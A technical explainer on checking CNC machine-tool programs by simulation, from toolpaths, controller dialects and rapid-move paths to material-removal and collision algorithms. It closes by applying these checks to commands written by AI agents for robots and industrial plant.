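# Simulating machine code before it runs: from CNC toolpath checking to AI-written commands for robots and industrial plant

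## How machine-tool programs are generated and checked before cutting

In computer numerical control (CNC), a computer runs a written program to operate a machine tool, usually a mill or a lathe. John Parsons, IBM and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first such machines in the 1950s, according to HSMWorks' *Fundamentals of CNC Machining* (2016), a textbook from a maker of machining software. Aerospace, medical and electronics firms now use them to make finished parts and the molds that shape other parts.

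A CNC machine executes its program exactly as written, so a mistake can drive a spinning tool into a steel vise. Shops therefore check a new program before cutting, first on a screen and then by running it slowly on the machine. This old, routine practice now matters beyond the machine shop because AI systems have begun to write commands for machine tools, robots, laboratory equipment and industrial plant, where a wrong line can also break something or hurt someone.

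### From design model to moving tool

A part starts as a three-dimensional design model. The programmer opens the model in computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software and enters a coordinate system and the size and shape of the stock (the raw block to be cut). The programmer then chooses the cutting process, the tool, its speeds, and the surfaces of the model that the tool should follow. The software computes a toolpath from those choices.

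A second program, the post-processor, then translates the toolpath into G-code, the text language that most CNC machines execute. G-code has an official standard, RS-274D, but nobody enforces it, and each builder's machines use a slightly different dialect. Autodesk, which sells the CAM package Fusion, advises users who need a new post-processor to start with a sample program close to their machine's dialect and change it until it fits. HSMWorks teaches a nine-step workflow in which the programmer verifies the toolpath before this translation, so the check does not cover the G-code.

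The last computer in the chain is the controller on the machine itself. It reads the program one line at a time and sends a signal to the motor on each axis. The motor turns a screw that moves the table or the spindle column. A sensor on the screw measures the actual position, and the controller compares it with the commanded one. Most machines can hold each axis within 0.0002 inch this way. This loop moves the tool accurately to the commanded position but does not check whether a clamp is already there.

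### Six lines of G-code

HSMWorks prints a short sample program that cuts a square outline and drills a hole. These lines come from its opening, with the coolant command and one intermediate move left out. Distances are in inches.

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `T1 M6` | Loads tool 1, a quarter-inch milling cutter, into the spindle |
| `S9200 M3` | Starts the spindle clockwise at 9,200 revolutions per minute |
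| `G54` | Selects the first work offset, so that coordinates count from a chosen point on the workpiece |
| `G00 X-0.025 Y-0.275` | Makes a rapid move, at the machine's top speed, to a position near the corner of the part |
| `G43 Z1. H1` | Applies tool-length offset 1 and brings the tip to one inch above the part's zero height |
| `G01 Z-0.1 F18.` | Lowers the tool at 18 inches per minute to 0.1 inch below zero |

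The fifth line has no motion code. `G00` stays in force until another motion code replaces it, so the move down to one inch is also a rapid move. If `G01` were missing from the last line, the tool would drop to cutting depth at full speed. The trade magazine Modern Machine Shop's *Key CNC Concept #10* describes the same mistake in a drilling command, which makes the machine drill the hole at rapid speed, breaking the drill and possibly injuring the operator.

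`G54` and `H1` name registers in the controller's memory, and the values in those registers are not in the program. The operator enters them at the machine because the programmer can't know them in advance. A vise never goes back on the table in exactly the same place, and a replacement tool almost never sits in its holder at the same height as the old one.

To set the work offset, the operator moves the spindle from its home position to a corner of the part and stores the distance travelled, which in the textbook's example is 14.2567 inches in X and 6.6597 in Y. To set the tool-length offset, the operator lowers each tool until it just touches a precision block on the table and stores that distance. The operator also measures from the top of the block to the part's zero height and stores the result as the Z value of the work offset, which the controller adds to the tool-length offset.

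The same file can therefore make a good part or cause a crash, depending on the values someone typed into a table. If those values put the tool one inch too low, the fifth line, which should stop the tip an inch above the part, brings it down onto the surface at rapid speed.

### The errors that shops look for

Five kinds of error account for most of the worry:

- A collision: the tool, its holder or the spindle strikes the vise, a clamp or the machine itself.
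- A cut into the finished part, where the tool removes metal that the design needs.
- Material left behind that the design does not have.
- A move beyond the travel of an axis.
- A rapid move into stock, which can chip or break the tool.

Machinists often call the second error a gouge, but usage varies. The guide *You Don't Run G-Code Without Testing It, Do You?* from CNCCookbook, a website that sells a G-code simulator, uses the word only for contact with the part at rapid speed.

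Rapid moves are the most dangerous because of their speed. On some machines they exceed 1,000 inches per minute, about 17 inches per second, and according to HSMWorks such a move can crash the machine before the operator reaches the emergency stop. Their route may also be unexpected. Under `G00` each axis runs at its own maximum speed until it arrives, so the tool can follow a bent path and hit something even when the straight line between the two points is clear.

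Crashing a machine tool is expensive. The University of Florida's *CNC Mill Training Resources* puts the cost of replacing the laboratory's mill at about $80,000. In a factory, lost production usually costs far more than the repair, according to Modern Machine Shop.

The controller catches few of these errors. If the programmer types `G101`, a code that most machines lack, the program halts with an alarm. The controller also raises an alarm if an axis runs past its limit or if the two ends of an arc lie at different distances from its center. But typing X for Z, or transposing two digits, usually produces a valid command. CAM software prevents most typing errors and most errors in the basic motions. It can still produce a program with the wrong speed, too deep a cut or a poor choice of clamping, and it doesn't control the offsets that the operator measures later.

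### The usual order of checks

The cheapest check is a drawing of the path on a screen, which machinists call a backplot. In the simulator that CNCCookbook sells, rapid moves appear in red and cutting moves in green, so a red line through the part, or an excursion far outside it, stands out at once. (Most CAM packages draw their version from the toolpath and not from the final G-code.)

A full simulation adds solid models, supplied by the user, of the stock, the tool and its holder, the vise and sometimes the whole machine. The software removes virtual material as the program runs. It can then compare what remains with the design model and, as CNCCookbook's *5 Ways GCode Simulators Test Your CNC Programs* explains, color the places where the program cut too deep or not deep enough.

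A simulation that reports no collisions may not have checked for all of them, depending on how the user set it up. Autodesk's *Simulation for manufacturing* describes an animation that the user watches and a verification that runs in the background. By default, the animation skips collision detection to save computing time, and the verification does it instead. Without a machine model, the simulation covers the tool and the stock but not the movements of the machine around them. Users can also exclude pairs of machine components from collision checks to save time, and Autodesk's *Check for issues during simulation* warns that the software does not report collisions between excluded pairs.

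Many controllers have a built-in graphic simulator. Iowa State University's *CNC* course has students run it before every first cut, but cautions that while it finds errors in the code, it does not reveal a wrong work or tool offset, so "you might still crash a tool."

The next checks take place on the machine. In a machine-lock run, the controller executes the entire program while the three axes stay still, so the operator can relax. The spindle still turns and the alarms still work. The run confirms that the controller can read the whole program. Modern Machine Shop considers it unnecessary for CAM output, which should have no syntax mistakes left.

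The next step is a dry run, in which the axes move but cut nothing. In Modern Machine Shop's procedure, the clamps are in place but there is no workpiece. The University of Florida's procedure raises the stored zero height by an inch or more, so that the whole program runs above the part. Students set rapid moves to 5 percent of full speed and keep one thumb on the start button and the other on the button that pauses motion. As each tool nears the part, they pause, stop the spindle, and compare the controller's "distance to go" display with the distance they measure. This is the first time in the sequence that anyone checks the stored offsets against the actual gap between tool and metal.

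In a dry run at the operator's chosen speed, rapid and cutting moves look alike, so the operator cannot see that a `G01` is missing. Modern Machine Shop therefore recommends another pass through the air at the programmed speeds.

All this takes time on a costly machine. Saving that time is the main selling point of simulators, and presumably also why people skip steps. *Verifying CNC Program Correctness Step 2*, in Modern Machine Shop, expresses amazement at how many companies skip the dry run, which the most basic classes teach.

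Operators are just as cautious when cutting the first real part. Most programmers bring the tool to within 0.1 inch of the surface at rapid speed, a gap too small to judge in a dry run. So the operator switches on single-block mode, which stops the machine after every line, and steps through each approach. Recommended rapid settings range from 5 percent at both universities to 25 percent at HSMWorks. The University of Florida also starts each tool at 60 percent of its spindle speed and 40 percent of its feed rate, then raises both slowly if nothing looks, sounds, feels or smells wrong.

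To avoid scrapping the part, the operator can first enter an offset that leaves some extra metal, measure the result, correct the offset and cut again. Once the part measures correctly, production can start. If anyone changes the program, the University of Florida requires a new proof of the changed portion and the tools involved.

### When an AI system writes the commands

Simulation is an early check in machining, and a person with a hand near the stop button does the remaining checks. Anyone who wants to use simulation for AI-written commands has to decide how much of the later checking to adopt as well.

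An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and issues actions through software tools, usually over many steps. Some of those actions can move physical things. An agent might write G-code for a mill, a motion script for a robot arm, or a sequence of transfers for a pipetting machine. In a factory or a water works, it might write code for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors and switches valves, motors and other equipment. A simulation check can first run the proposed commands in a model of the equipment and pass them on only if the run shows no error. Engineers call the model a digital twin when it represents one particular machine or workplace and is kept up to date with data from the real one.

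Software developers have another safeguard for untrusted code, the sandbox, which is an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside it. Simulation differs in that it predicts the code's effects, though the two are easy to confuse because a simulator usually runs on an isolated computer too.

Running ordinary software in a sandbox limits the damage it can do and often shows what it would do outside. If a script deletes the wrong files, it deletes only copies, and the developer learns what it would have done to the originals. This works because the sandbox contains the same kind of files as the system outside. Sending a motor command such as `G01 Z-0.1` to an isolated computer with no mill attached also breaks nothing, but it doesn't show whether a vise jaw is in the way, because the sandbox contains no jaw. Running the command on a real mill would show this,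 but it might crash the tool into the jaw.

A machinist can check a program with a machine-lock run, in which the control executes every line without moving the axes. This is safe, but a program that passes can still contain serious motion errors. Finding those errors without moving the axes requires a model of the machine, the vise and the stock, and the check is only as accurate as that model.

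Containment is still useful because an agent with a direct connection to the controller could send a command without any check, by accident or otherwise. A sandbox can block that connection, so that every command has to go through the simulation first.

It is harder to settle whether the simulation deserves this position, because conditions for it are unusually good in a machine shop. The complete program exists before the first move, and the same program with the same offsets should command the same motions each time. The machine, vise and stock are solid bodies whose shapes can be measured, so most of the errors on the list are geometric. A design model shows what the finished part should look like. An operator measures the offsets and watches the first run.

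Few of these conditions hold automatically when an AI agent writes the commands. The agent may choose each command only after seeing the result of the last, which leaves no complete program to simulate. A robot may work among objects that people keep moving, some commands control liquids or chemical reactions rather than solid bodies, and a PLC program runs in a repeating loop. How far the machining check carries over depends on which of the shop's conditions it needs and whether those still hold.

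## Simulating the code that the controller will execute

In the HSMWorks workflow, the programmer simulates the toolpath before the post-processor translates it into G-code. That check can reveal a clamp in the wrong place, but not an error that the post-processor or the controller introduces later.

### Errors that enter after the toolpath

*How machining processes can be accurately simulated and verified*, a trade article from ETMM, identifies post-processors and programmers' mistakes as the two main sources of program errors. It recommends a simulator called Vericut.

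A post-processor can write a number that is right for one dialect and wrong for another. Hurco's *G Code Table* covers BNC and ISNC, two dialects that Hurco's machines accept. The line `G04 P30` pauses the machine for 0.3 seconds in BNC, but for 0.03 or 0.003 seconds in ISNC, depending on a setting. When absolute coordinates are in force, the numbers `I` and `J` in an arc command give the position of the arc's center in BNC, but the distance to the center from the arc's starting point in ISNC. The same line therefore describes two different arcs unless the tool starts at zero.

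The G-code can also contain motions that the CAM simulation left out, such as trips to the tool changer. Siemens makes both the NX CAM package and SINUMERIK controllers. Its marketing manager Sashko Kurciski warns in *How NX CAM simulation capabilities validate machines and processes* (2020) that differences between the CAM toolpath and the G-code can cause costly errors on the shop floor.

Tebis' *Detecting and preventing collisions* argues for checking inside the CAM system. Tebis sells such a system, just as ETMM's article favors a product that checks G-code. If the programmer works from the start with exact models of the machine, tools and clamps, the software finds a collision while it is still easy to fix. The fix is also kept when the part changes and the software generates a new program, whereas a programmer who corrected the G-code by hand has to repeat the correction and simulate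 it again.

Those are good reasons to check early, but Tebis then sends the G-code straight to the machine on the grounds that it is already "completely collision-checked." That is true only if the post-processor and the controller reproduce the checked path exactly, which they often fail to do for rapid moves.

### A rapid move that clears the clamp only on the screen

Suppose that a tool 10 mm in diameter stands at (0, 0) and the next line is `G00 X100 Y40`, in millimeters. A clamp occupies the area from 35 to 45 in X and from 30 to 45 in Y, and the tool is low enough to hit it. The CAM system draws a straight line to the target. The nearest part of the clamp is its corner at (45, 30), and the distance from that corner to the line y = 0.4x is

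|0.4 × 45 − 30| / √(1 + 0.4²) = 12 / 1.077 ≈ 11.1 mm.

The tool's radius takes up 5 mm of this, which leaves a gap of 6.1 mm, so the move passes.

Now suppose that the controller drives both axes at the same speed until each arrives. Both have moved 40 mm when Y finishes, so the tool heads for (40, 40) and would then continue along X. That point is inside the clamp. The tool's edge touches the clamp's corner at (35, 30) when its center reaches (30, 30).

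Other controllers would take other routes:

| How the controller makes the move | Where the path bends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Nowhere | Clears the clamp by 6.1 mm |
| Both axes at equal speed | (40, 40) | Hits the clamp |
| X twice as fast as Y | (80, 40) | Clears the clamp by 1.7 mm |
| Along X first, then diagonally | (60, 0) | Clears the clamp by 25 mm |

The G-code is the same in every row, so simulating it instead of the CAM toolpath doesn't help unless the simulator models how this particular controller makes a rapid move.

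Manufacturers differ on whether a rapid move follows a straight line. Haas Automation's *Mill Operator's Manual* (2020) warns that it generally does not follow a single straight line. Beckhoff's *Rapid traverse (G00)* describes a controller that starts and finishes all axes together, which keeps the path straight. Hurco lets the user choose between a straight line, which is the default, and a path that combines a 45-degree leg with a leg parallel to one axis.

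On a SINUMERIK controller, whether a rapid move follows a straight line can change within one program. Siemens' programming manual *Fundamentals* (2013) gives one command for straight rapids and another that lets each axis move independently, and warns that the second can cause collisions. Even after the second command, the controller moves in a straight line when certain other functions are active, such as the mode that `G64` selects. A setting from many lines earlier can therefore determine whether the tool hits a clamp.

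Siemens' *NX Machine tool makes rapids into doglegs* explains that NX always draws the straight line because it cannot predict what the controller will do. (The bent path is usually called a "dogleg".) Siemens suggests raising the tool to a safe height before any rapid move, or replacing the rapid with a `G01` cutting move at the machine's highest feed rate. The controller makes a `G01` move in a straight line, so the machine follows the path on the screen. Turning down the rapid speed gives the operator more time to react but doesn't straighten the path.

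### What a virtual controller calculates

A virtual controller is a program that does the controller's calculations on an ordinary computer. It reads the G-code and works out the axis positions, and a 3D simulation uses those positions to move its solid models.

A simulator first parses the code, splitting each line into letters and the numbers that belong to them. How it should read those numbers depends on the machine. On a Haas mill, `G04 P10.` pauses for ten seconds and `G04 P10` pauses for ten milliseconds, so a parser that treats both numbers as 10 gets one of the pauses wrong by a factor of a thousand.

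The virtual controller then updates the settings that, like `G00`, persist from line to line. Some values persist when a programmer might not expect them to. On the mills that Haas Automation describes, `P` sets both the pause in `G04` and the pause at the bottom of each hole in a canned cycle, a single code that repeats a drilling sequence at every new position. A `G04` in the middle of a canned cycle therefore changes the pause in the later holes. If a command for milling a circular pocket doesn't specify a tool size, the controller uses the last one, even if the program has since cancelled it. A simulator that discarded the cancelled value could show a pocket of the wrong size.

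A program can also overwrite the offsets that the operator entered. On a Haas mill, the line `G10 L2 P1 G91 X6.0` shifts the first work offset by six inches. If the simulator loads the offset table once and ignores this line, it will show every later cut that uses that offset six inches from its true position.

Programs can also do arithmetic with variables, skip lines under stated conditions, and call macros, which are stored subprograms that often come from the machine's builder. The virtual controller needs copies of those macros. It also needs values that a real machine would measure during the run. For example, the `G31` command moves a probe until it touches something and stores the position in a variable, which later lines can use as a coordinate. In a simulation, someone has to supply that position, and will probably supply the expected one. If a real probe touches nothing, the Haas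 controller stores the end point of the move and continues the program, and a simulation that used the expected position won't show what happens next.

A five-axis machine needs a further conversion. It typically has three straight axes and two rotary ones, while the CAM toolpath describes only where the tool tip is and which way the tool points relative to the part. The post-processor or the controller has to find five axis positions that produce this, and there is usually more than one solution. Take a machine whose table tilts by an angle A and turns by an angle C. In one common arrangement, the direction of the tool as seen from the part is

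(sin A sin C, sin A cos C, cos A).

Replacing A with −A and C with C + 180° leaves all three numbers unchanged. A tilt of 30° with C at 0° therefore gives the same cut as a tilt of −30° with C at 180°. But the table swings through different space each time, and it may hit the spindle in only one case. Kurciski considers it extremely important to know which solution the controller will use.

The simulator checks travel limits after this conversion because the limits apply to the axes, not to the tool tip. One solution may stay within them while the other exceeds them.

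Finally, the simulator calculates the order and timing of moves. When a rapid line contains X, Y and Z, a Hurco controller checks whether the tool is leaving the part or approaching it. If the tool is leaving, Z moves first, so the tool rises before it travels sideways. If it is approaching, Z moves last. A simulator that moved all three axes together would show a different path.

Timing matters even more on machines with several channels, where each channel runs its own program so that two tools can cut the same part at once. The tools may collide when both programs run together, even if neither program causes a collision alone. The simulator therefore has to work out when each motion happens in both programs, including how long one channel waits for the other.

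### Imitating the controller or running its own software

Some virtual controllers imitate many makes of machine. Vericut's *CNC Simulation Software* promises that its simulation behaves identically to the physical machine, and Hexagon's *NCSIMUL Machine* advertises that its product reads any G-code and any builder's macros, on an unlimited number of channels. Neither company supports its claims with measurements. Still, a generic simulator suits a shop with machines from several builders. Its accuracy depends on whether someone has correctly described each controller's peculiarities, including details such as how it reads a decimal point in a pause command.

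The alternative is to run the control maker's own software offline. Siemens' *SINUMERIK Integrate Run MyVNCK Reference* (2013) describes a virtual kernel compiled from the same software modules as the real controller. It accepts the real machine's data files and subprograms. It gives every event a time stamp that corresponds to clock time on the real machine, although the simulation usually runs much faster.

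A shop can connect this kernel to Vericut. Vericut's *840D Virtual NC Kernel and Interface (VNCK)* explains that the Siemens software then reads the G-code in Vericut's place, calculates the axis positions and sends them to Vericut, which moves the models and removes the virtual metal. To set this up, the shop copies an archive file containing the machine parameters, axis definitions and subprograms from the physical controller. On SINUMERIK controllers, the machine data include the rapid speed of each axis, which helps determine whether there is a collision in the clamp example.

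The kernel handles only programs for one family of controllers. Each version matches a particular release of the control software, so an update to the real machine can leave the virtual one out of date. The kernel also doesn't carry out tool changes, pallet changes or coolant commands, which a PLC handles on the real machine. With the kernel alone, someone has to define how Vericut simulates each of them. Leaving out tool changes matters because they can involve large movements close to the part. The first version of the link didn't support turning or coordinate several channels with Vericut's own models.

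Newer products close part of this gap. Siemens' *Run MyVirtual Machine* uses the company's original PLC technology as well as its motion control. Vericut's *Seamless Integration* describes a link that sends Run MyVirtual Machine the program, tools and offsets to interpret. Siemens claimed in its advertising that users of the earlier kernel could verify programs "almost 100% offline," and it shipped the kernel with a separate document listing its restrictions.

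In principle, a simulator and a controller can use the same interpreter. *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter*, by Kramer, Proctor and Messina, describes one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that runs either as a stand-alone program or inside a machine controller. A shop that used it both ways would still have to give both copies the same settings, but it would not have to rely on an imitation of the controller's interpreter.

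### Testing what will actually run

In general, a simulation should test the lowest-level version of the program that will be deployed, in the interpreter that will run it. Any translation after the check can add an error that the check won't catch. The deployed version includes the machine parameters, subprograms and offsets as well as the program text. If someone edits a line after the simulation, the machine runs an untested program.

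Checks at higher levels are still worth doing, because a programmer can see in the CAM system why a tool is where it is, which is hard to work out from thousands of lines of coordinates. But whether the program may run should depend on the low-level check.

AI systems produce commands at several levels, and what this principle requires depends on the level.

An AI model might write a short script for a robot arm to pick up a vial and place it in a rack. A person can read the script and check whether it specifies the right vial. But as with a CAM toolpath, later stages determine much of the motion. The command to pick up the vial doesn't include a path. A library function may find the vial with a camera, a motion planner calculates a route, and the robot's controller executes it.

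Running the script with simplified stand-ins for those functions tests the order of the steps but not the motion. A better test keeps the real library and planner and replaces only the bottom layer, much as PRISM, a system for laboratory protocols, swaps real device drivers for simulated ones.

The program makes the same function calls in the same order if the library and all the sensor readings are the same. The robot's route may still differ, because many planners search at random and can find a different way past the same obstacle on the next run. The engineer can avoid this by saving the route from the simulation and making the robot follow it, if nothing in the workspace has moved.

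The model might instead write low-level commands, such as G-code, a list of joint positions for a robot, or values for a PLC. Engineers can test the PLC values in an emulator, and they can check G-code and joint positions in almost the same way as existing machining programs. Replaying the same commands on a virtual controller, with the same starting state and controller settings, should produce the same axis positions every time. If a command waits for a sensor, the replay also needs the recorded reading. The replay does not include the response of the real motors and materials.

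When an AI agent chooses its commands one at a time, engineers can check in advance only the commands it has already proposed. They can replay the session once it is over.

Some robots run on a **learned policy**, a neural network that turns camera images directly into motions many times a second. The network computes each motion only after the images arrive, so there is no program of motions to inspect beforehand. The deployed version consists of the network, with millions or billions of numerical weights, and the software that prepares the images and passes the motions to the robot.

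Engineers can feed recorded images to the network. It will produce the same motions if the weights, software and random numbers are the same and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. But the recording is valid only while the robot moves as it did during the recording. If a retrained network moved the arm a centimeter further to the left, the real camera would capture images that the recording doesn't contain. From then on a simulator has to generate the images, and the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

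Simulating a policy also gives weaker assurance than simulating a G-code file, which shows a machinist the motions that the machine is about to make. Running a policy through ten thousand simulated scenes gives an engineer only an estimate of how often it fails in scenes of that kind, and the next real scene may be different.

Some policies produce a short stretch of motion at a time, and a simulator can check each stretch as a list of low-level commands before the robot moves. This restores part of the machinist's check for perhaps a second of motion. The simulator cannot check the next stretch in advance, because the policy will choose it from images that the camera has not yet taken.

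## Computing removed material and detecting collisions

A virtual controller turns a program into a list of axis positions. The simulator uses these positions to calculate what metal the tool removes and whether any two bodies touch that shouldn't. Both calculations start from the swept volume, which is all the space a body passes through during a move.

### Stock minus swept volume

Let T(t) be the set of points that the cutting part of the tool occupies at time t, with t running from 0 at the start of the move to 1 at the end. The swept volume S is the union of all these sets:

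S = ⋃ T(t), for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

Sullivan, Erdim and colleagues (2012), in *High Accuracy NC Milling Simulation Using Composite Adaptively Sampled Distance Fields*, describe cutting as a subtraction. If W₁ is the workpiece before the move and W₂ the workpiece after it, then

removed metal = W₁ ∩ S, and W₂ = W₁ − S.

Suppose a flat-ended cutter 10 mm in diameter moves 100 mm in a straight line, 2 mm below the surface of a large block. Seen from above, it sweeps a rectangle of 100 by 10 mm with a half circle at each end, an area of about 1,079 mm², so it removes 2,157 mm³ of metal. A second pass, parallel to the first and 6 mm to one side, sweeps the same volume but removes only 1,312 mm³, because part of its path is already empty. The simulator has to update the workpiece after every move to calculate the removed volume correctly.

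The difficult part is finding the surface of S. *High-Accuracy and Efficient Simulation of Numerical Control Machining Using Tri-Level Grid* (2025) divides it into the tool's surface at the start, the tool's surface at the end, and an envelope between them. A point on the tool lies on the envelope only when it is moving along the tool's surface, which means v · n = 0, where v is the point's velocity and n is the direction perpendicular to the tool's surface.

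A ball-ended cutter moving along a straight path sweeps out a capsule. Exact methods exist for straight moves in general, but according to *Swept Volume Computation with Enhanced Geometric Detail Preservation* (2025), they do not extend to rotations. On a five-axis machine, the tool tilts as it travels, so the points that satisfy the equation keep changing. MachineWorks, a British company that sells simulation software to CAM developers, began working on five-axis sweeps in the late 1990s. It first released a method that always stays within the user's tolerance in 2015.

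Sullivan and colleagues calculate how far a point is from the swept volume without constructing the volume's surface. Their software holds the tool still and applies the tool's motion to the point in reverse. The shortest distance between the tool and the path the point traces is the point's distance from the swept volume. For a straight move, the software only has to measure the distance from a line segment to a stationary tool.

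### Exact solid models

Before this kind of software was available, manufacturers often tested a program by cutting plastic, wax or wood. *Approximate methods for simulation and verification of numerically controlled machining programs* (Jerard, Hussaini and colleagues, 1989) traces the first attempts to replace those trial cuts. In 1978 Gossard and Tsuchiya published a method based on set theory for lathe programs. *The Role of Solid Modelling in Machining-Process Modelling and NC Verification* (Voelcker and Hunt, 1981) then described using solid models to check programs automatically.

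A solid model stores a shape either as a combination of simple bodies, such as blocks and cylinders, or as a list of faces, edges and corners. It can represent any machined part. Its errors come from rounding in the arithmetic and from any flat facets the software uses in place of curved surfaces.

The drawback is computing time. Jerard and colleagues report that with combinations of simple bodies, the time grew with the fourth power of the number of moves, so a program with ten times as many moves took 10,000 times as long to simulate. A complex program might have ten thousand moves. According to MachineWorks, a designer may need tens or hundreds of subtractions to model a part, whereas a toolpath can require millions.

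This remained a problem even with faster computers. Sullivan and colleagues ran a program with about 340,000 tool positions through a commercial solid modeler that stores a list of faces and edges. The list grew to as many as 230,000 items, and each new cut took longer than the last. The run took more than nine hours, compared with 10.2 minutes using their own method.

### Height maps, dexels and voxels

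In the 1980s several researchers approximated the workpiece by measuring it along a fixed set of lines instead of modeling its exact shape. Computing time then grew only in proportion to the number of moves.

A **height map**, the simplest version, stores the height of the metal at each point of a horizontal grid. When the tool passes over a point, the software compares the stored height with the bottom of the swept volume and keeps the lower one. This suits a three-axis mill, which cuts from above. MachineWorks added such a model in 1996, which cut the time to check large three-axis jobs from tens of minutes with its solid model to about a minute. But a single height cannot describe a slot cut into the side of a block, with metal both above and below it.

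Vertical walls are also a problem because a wall can stand anywhere between two grid points without changing the height recorded at either. In *Quick NC Simulation & Verification for High Speed Machining*, Liu, Ma and colleagues subdivide only the grid cells at the walls, since walls cover little of the area seen from above. Even so, cells 0.1 mm wide locate a wall only to within 0.1 mm.

A **dexel**, short for "depth element", is a stored segment of material along a ray. Suppose a ray runs down through a block 100 mm thick that has a slot in its side between depths of 40 and 60 mm. The software stores two dexels for that ray, one from 0 to 40 mm and one from 60 to 100 mm. Cutting shortens, splits or deletes dexels.

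Van Hook introduced dexels in 1986, with one ray for each pixel on the screen. This made a convincing picture, but the user had to repeat the whole simulation to see the part from another side, and errors on the hidden side went undetected. Later programs attached the rays to the workpiece. Many CAM systems now use three perpendicular sets of rays, because a wall parallel to one set crosses another.

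**Voxels** are small cubes that fill the block, and the software deletes those inside the swept volume. They can represent any shape and work the same way in every direction, but the number needed grows very quickly as they get smaller.

Take a block of 300 by 300 by 100 mm and a spacing of 0.1 mm:

| Representation | Shapes it can store | Size of the model | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solid | Any | Grows with the number of cuts | Rounding and facets |
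| Height map | Surfaces visible from above | 9 million heights | Position of steep walls |
| Dexels, one direction | Any, but unevenly | 9 million rays | Surfaces nearly parallel to the rays |
| Dexels, three directions | Any | 15 million rays | Details thinner than the spacing |
| Voxels | Any | 9 billion cubes | Rounding in every direction |

The top of the block has 3,000 × 3,000 grid points, which gives 9 million vertical rays. Dividing the depth into 1,000 layers gives 9 billion voxels. If each ray needs eight bytes for one segment, the rays take up 72 megabytes. At one byte each, the voxels take up 9 gigabytes. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of rays by four and the number of voxels by eight. The rays also represent depth more precisely, because a dexel can end at any depth.

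A voxel program can save most of this memory by using large cubes inside the block and small ones only at the surface. The uncut block has a surface area of 300,000 mm², so it needs roughly 30 million of the smallest cubes. *High-Accuracy and Efficient Simulation* uses three sizes of cube, which was faster than using three sets of dexels in its two five-axis test cases.

Chakal, Kaarlela and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber-Physical Machine Tool Framework with a Real-Time Machining Process Digital Twin*, built a voxel model that follows a real Haas mill as it cuts. The voxels are cubes 0.78 mm wide, and each stores a number between 0 and 1 instead of "metal" or "empty", so the software can place the surface partway through a voxel. For ten drilled holes, the modeled depth differed from the commanded depth by 0.16 mm on average and by 0.67 mm at worst. The team did not compare the model with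 the depth of the real holes. The software may completely miss a cut thinner than a voxel. In one set of tests, halving the voxel width reduced the display from 39 frames per second to 2.3.

Dividing the workpiece into regions also speeds up the simulation, because each move affects only a few of them. *A Geometric Representation for the Real-Time Simulation of NC Machining Processes* (Moreno, Toro and colleagues, 2006) describes a simulator that stores the part as a stack of flat outlines and was designed to run inside a commercial controller. For one complex job that took 450 seconds to machine, the simulation took 4,215 seconds with a single region and 470 with 64.

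The method that Sullivan and colleagues developed combines such a division with exact formulas for each cut. They tested it on parallel passes of a ball-ended cutter 4 mm in diameter, spaced 0.1 mm apart. A cutter of radius r leaves ridges between passes a distance s apart, and their height is

h = r − √(r² − s²/4),

or 0.000625 mm in this case. The simulation was correct to within 4 millionths of a millimeter. When the team compared a simulated mask with a real one, the two agreed only down to details of about 0.05 mm. Below that, effects such as the bending of the tool became significant.

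Speed no longer seems to be a serious obstacle. In *A Brief History of Simulation in CAM Software*, Murtezaoglu (2025) writes that the simulator his company, ModuleWorks, sells can process many programs of one to three million lines in under ten seconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

### Comparing the cut shape with the design

A picture of the finished part does not show whether the part is right. Jerard and colleagues therefore distinguish simulation, which calculates the cut shape, from verification, which compares it with the design. If W is the cut workpiece and D the design, then

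gouges = D − W, and leftover material = W − D.

Some early programs had a model of the designed part but not of the stock, so they could detect gouges by checking whether the tool entered the designed part, but they couldn't detect leftover material.

In practice, neither set is ever completely empty, so the software has to test whether each difference is within tolerance. A part can be 10,000 times as large as its tolerance, and someone looking at a screen is unlikely to see an error of 0.1 mm.

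In 1983 Chappel proposed a method that Jerard and colleagues compare to mowing grass. The software places points across the design surface and extends a line outward from each until it reaches the edge of the stock. Each pass of the tool shortens the lines it crosses. A line that still stands above the surface at the end shows leftover material, and a line cut off below the surface shows a gouge. In both cases its length gives the size of the error. *Graphical Verification of Numerically Controlled Milling Programs for Sculptured Surface Parts* (Oliver, 1986) presents a related check for curved parts.

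For three-axis milling, Jerard and colleagues made all the lines vertical, which speeds up the calculation but exaggerates errors on steep walls. If θ is the angle between the vertical and the direction perpendicular to the wall, then

actual error ≈ vertical error × cos θ.

When θ is 80°, a layer of leftover metal 0.1 mm thick measures 0.58 mm vertically, so a good part would fail a check with a 0.2 mm tolerance. Multiplying the vertical measurement by cos θ removes this false alarm and adds almost no time, although the correction is unreliable near the edges of a surface.

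A tool that plunges between points cuts none of the lines, so the check can miss the gouge. Jerard and colleagues calculated how deep a missed gouge could be for each set of points. For a car's trunk lid, the maximum depth was 2.5 mm with 3,064 points and 0.75 mm with 10,761 points, while the computing time rose from 3 minutes to 10.

The limits were much worse for a five-axis program that cut a stamping die for a car door. The check could have missed a gouge 23.2 mm deep with 3,035 points, and one 6.3 mm deep with 12,047 points. Yet both sets of points, and a third of intermediate size, were equally effective at finding the program's actual errors, which included gouges of about 0.6 mm.

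That was probably because the tool was about 100 mm wide and moved only 2 or 3 mm at a time, so a bad stretch of path affected many points. A single stray plunge with a narrow drill is closer to the worst case. Someone checking code from a new source, such as a language model, should rely on the calculated limit rather than on the good results with CAM toolpaths.

A useful report also identifies the move that caused the error. Jerard and colleagues list the tool path that last cut each faulty point. In *NC milling simulation and dimensional verification via dexel representation*, the software calculates the errors while the simulation runs.

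### Collisions among tool, holder, fixture and machine

A collision check must allow the cutting edges to touch the stock during a cutting move, but not during a rapid one. The holder and spindle must never touch the stock. Nothing that moves with the spindle may touch the fixture, and the parts of the machine must stay clear of each other.

Checking these rules requires the current shape of the stock. Murtezaoglu recalls that his company's early simulator could detect machine collisions and cuts into the finished part, but not a rapid move through uncut metal, because it did not model material removal. A simulator that used the original stock throughout would report a false collision when a holder safely entered a pocket that an earlier tool had cleared.

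A machine model with 12 bodies has 66 pairs to test for collisions. ModuleWorks reduced this work by excluding pairs that can never meet and by simplifying the shapes.

The software can also calculate the shortest distance between two bodies and report a near miss if that distance is below a chosen limit. In the earlier example of a rapid move past a clamp, a machine whose X axis ran twice as fast as its Y axis cleared the clamp by 1.7 mm. With a limit of 2 mm, the software would report that move.

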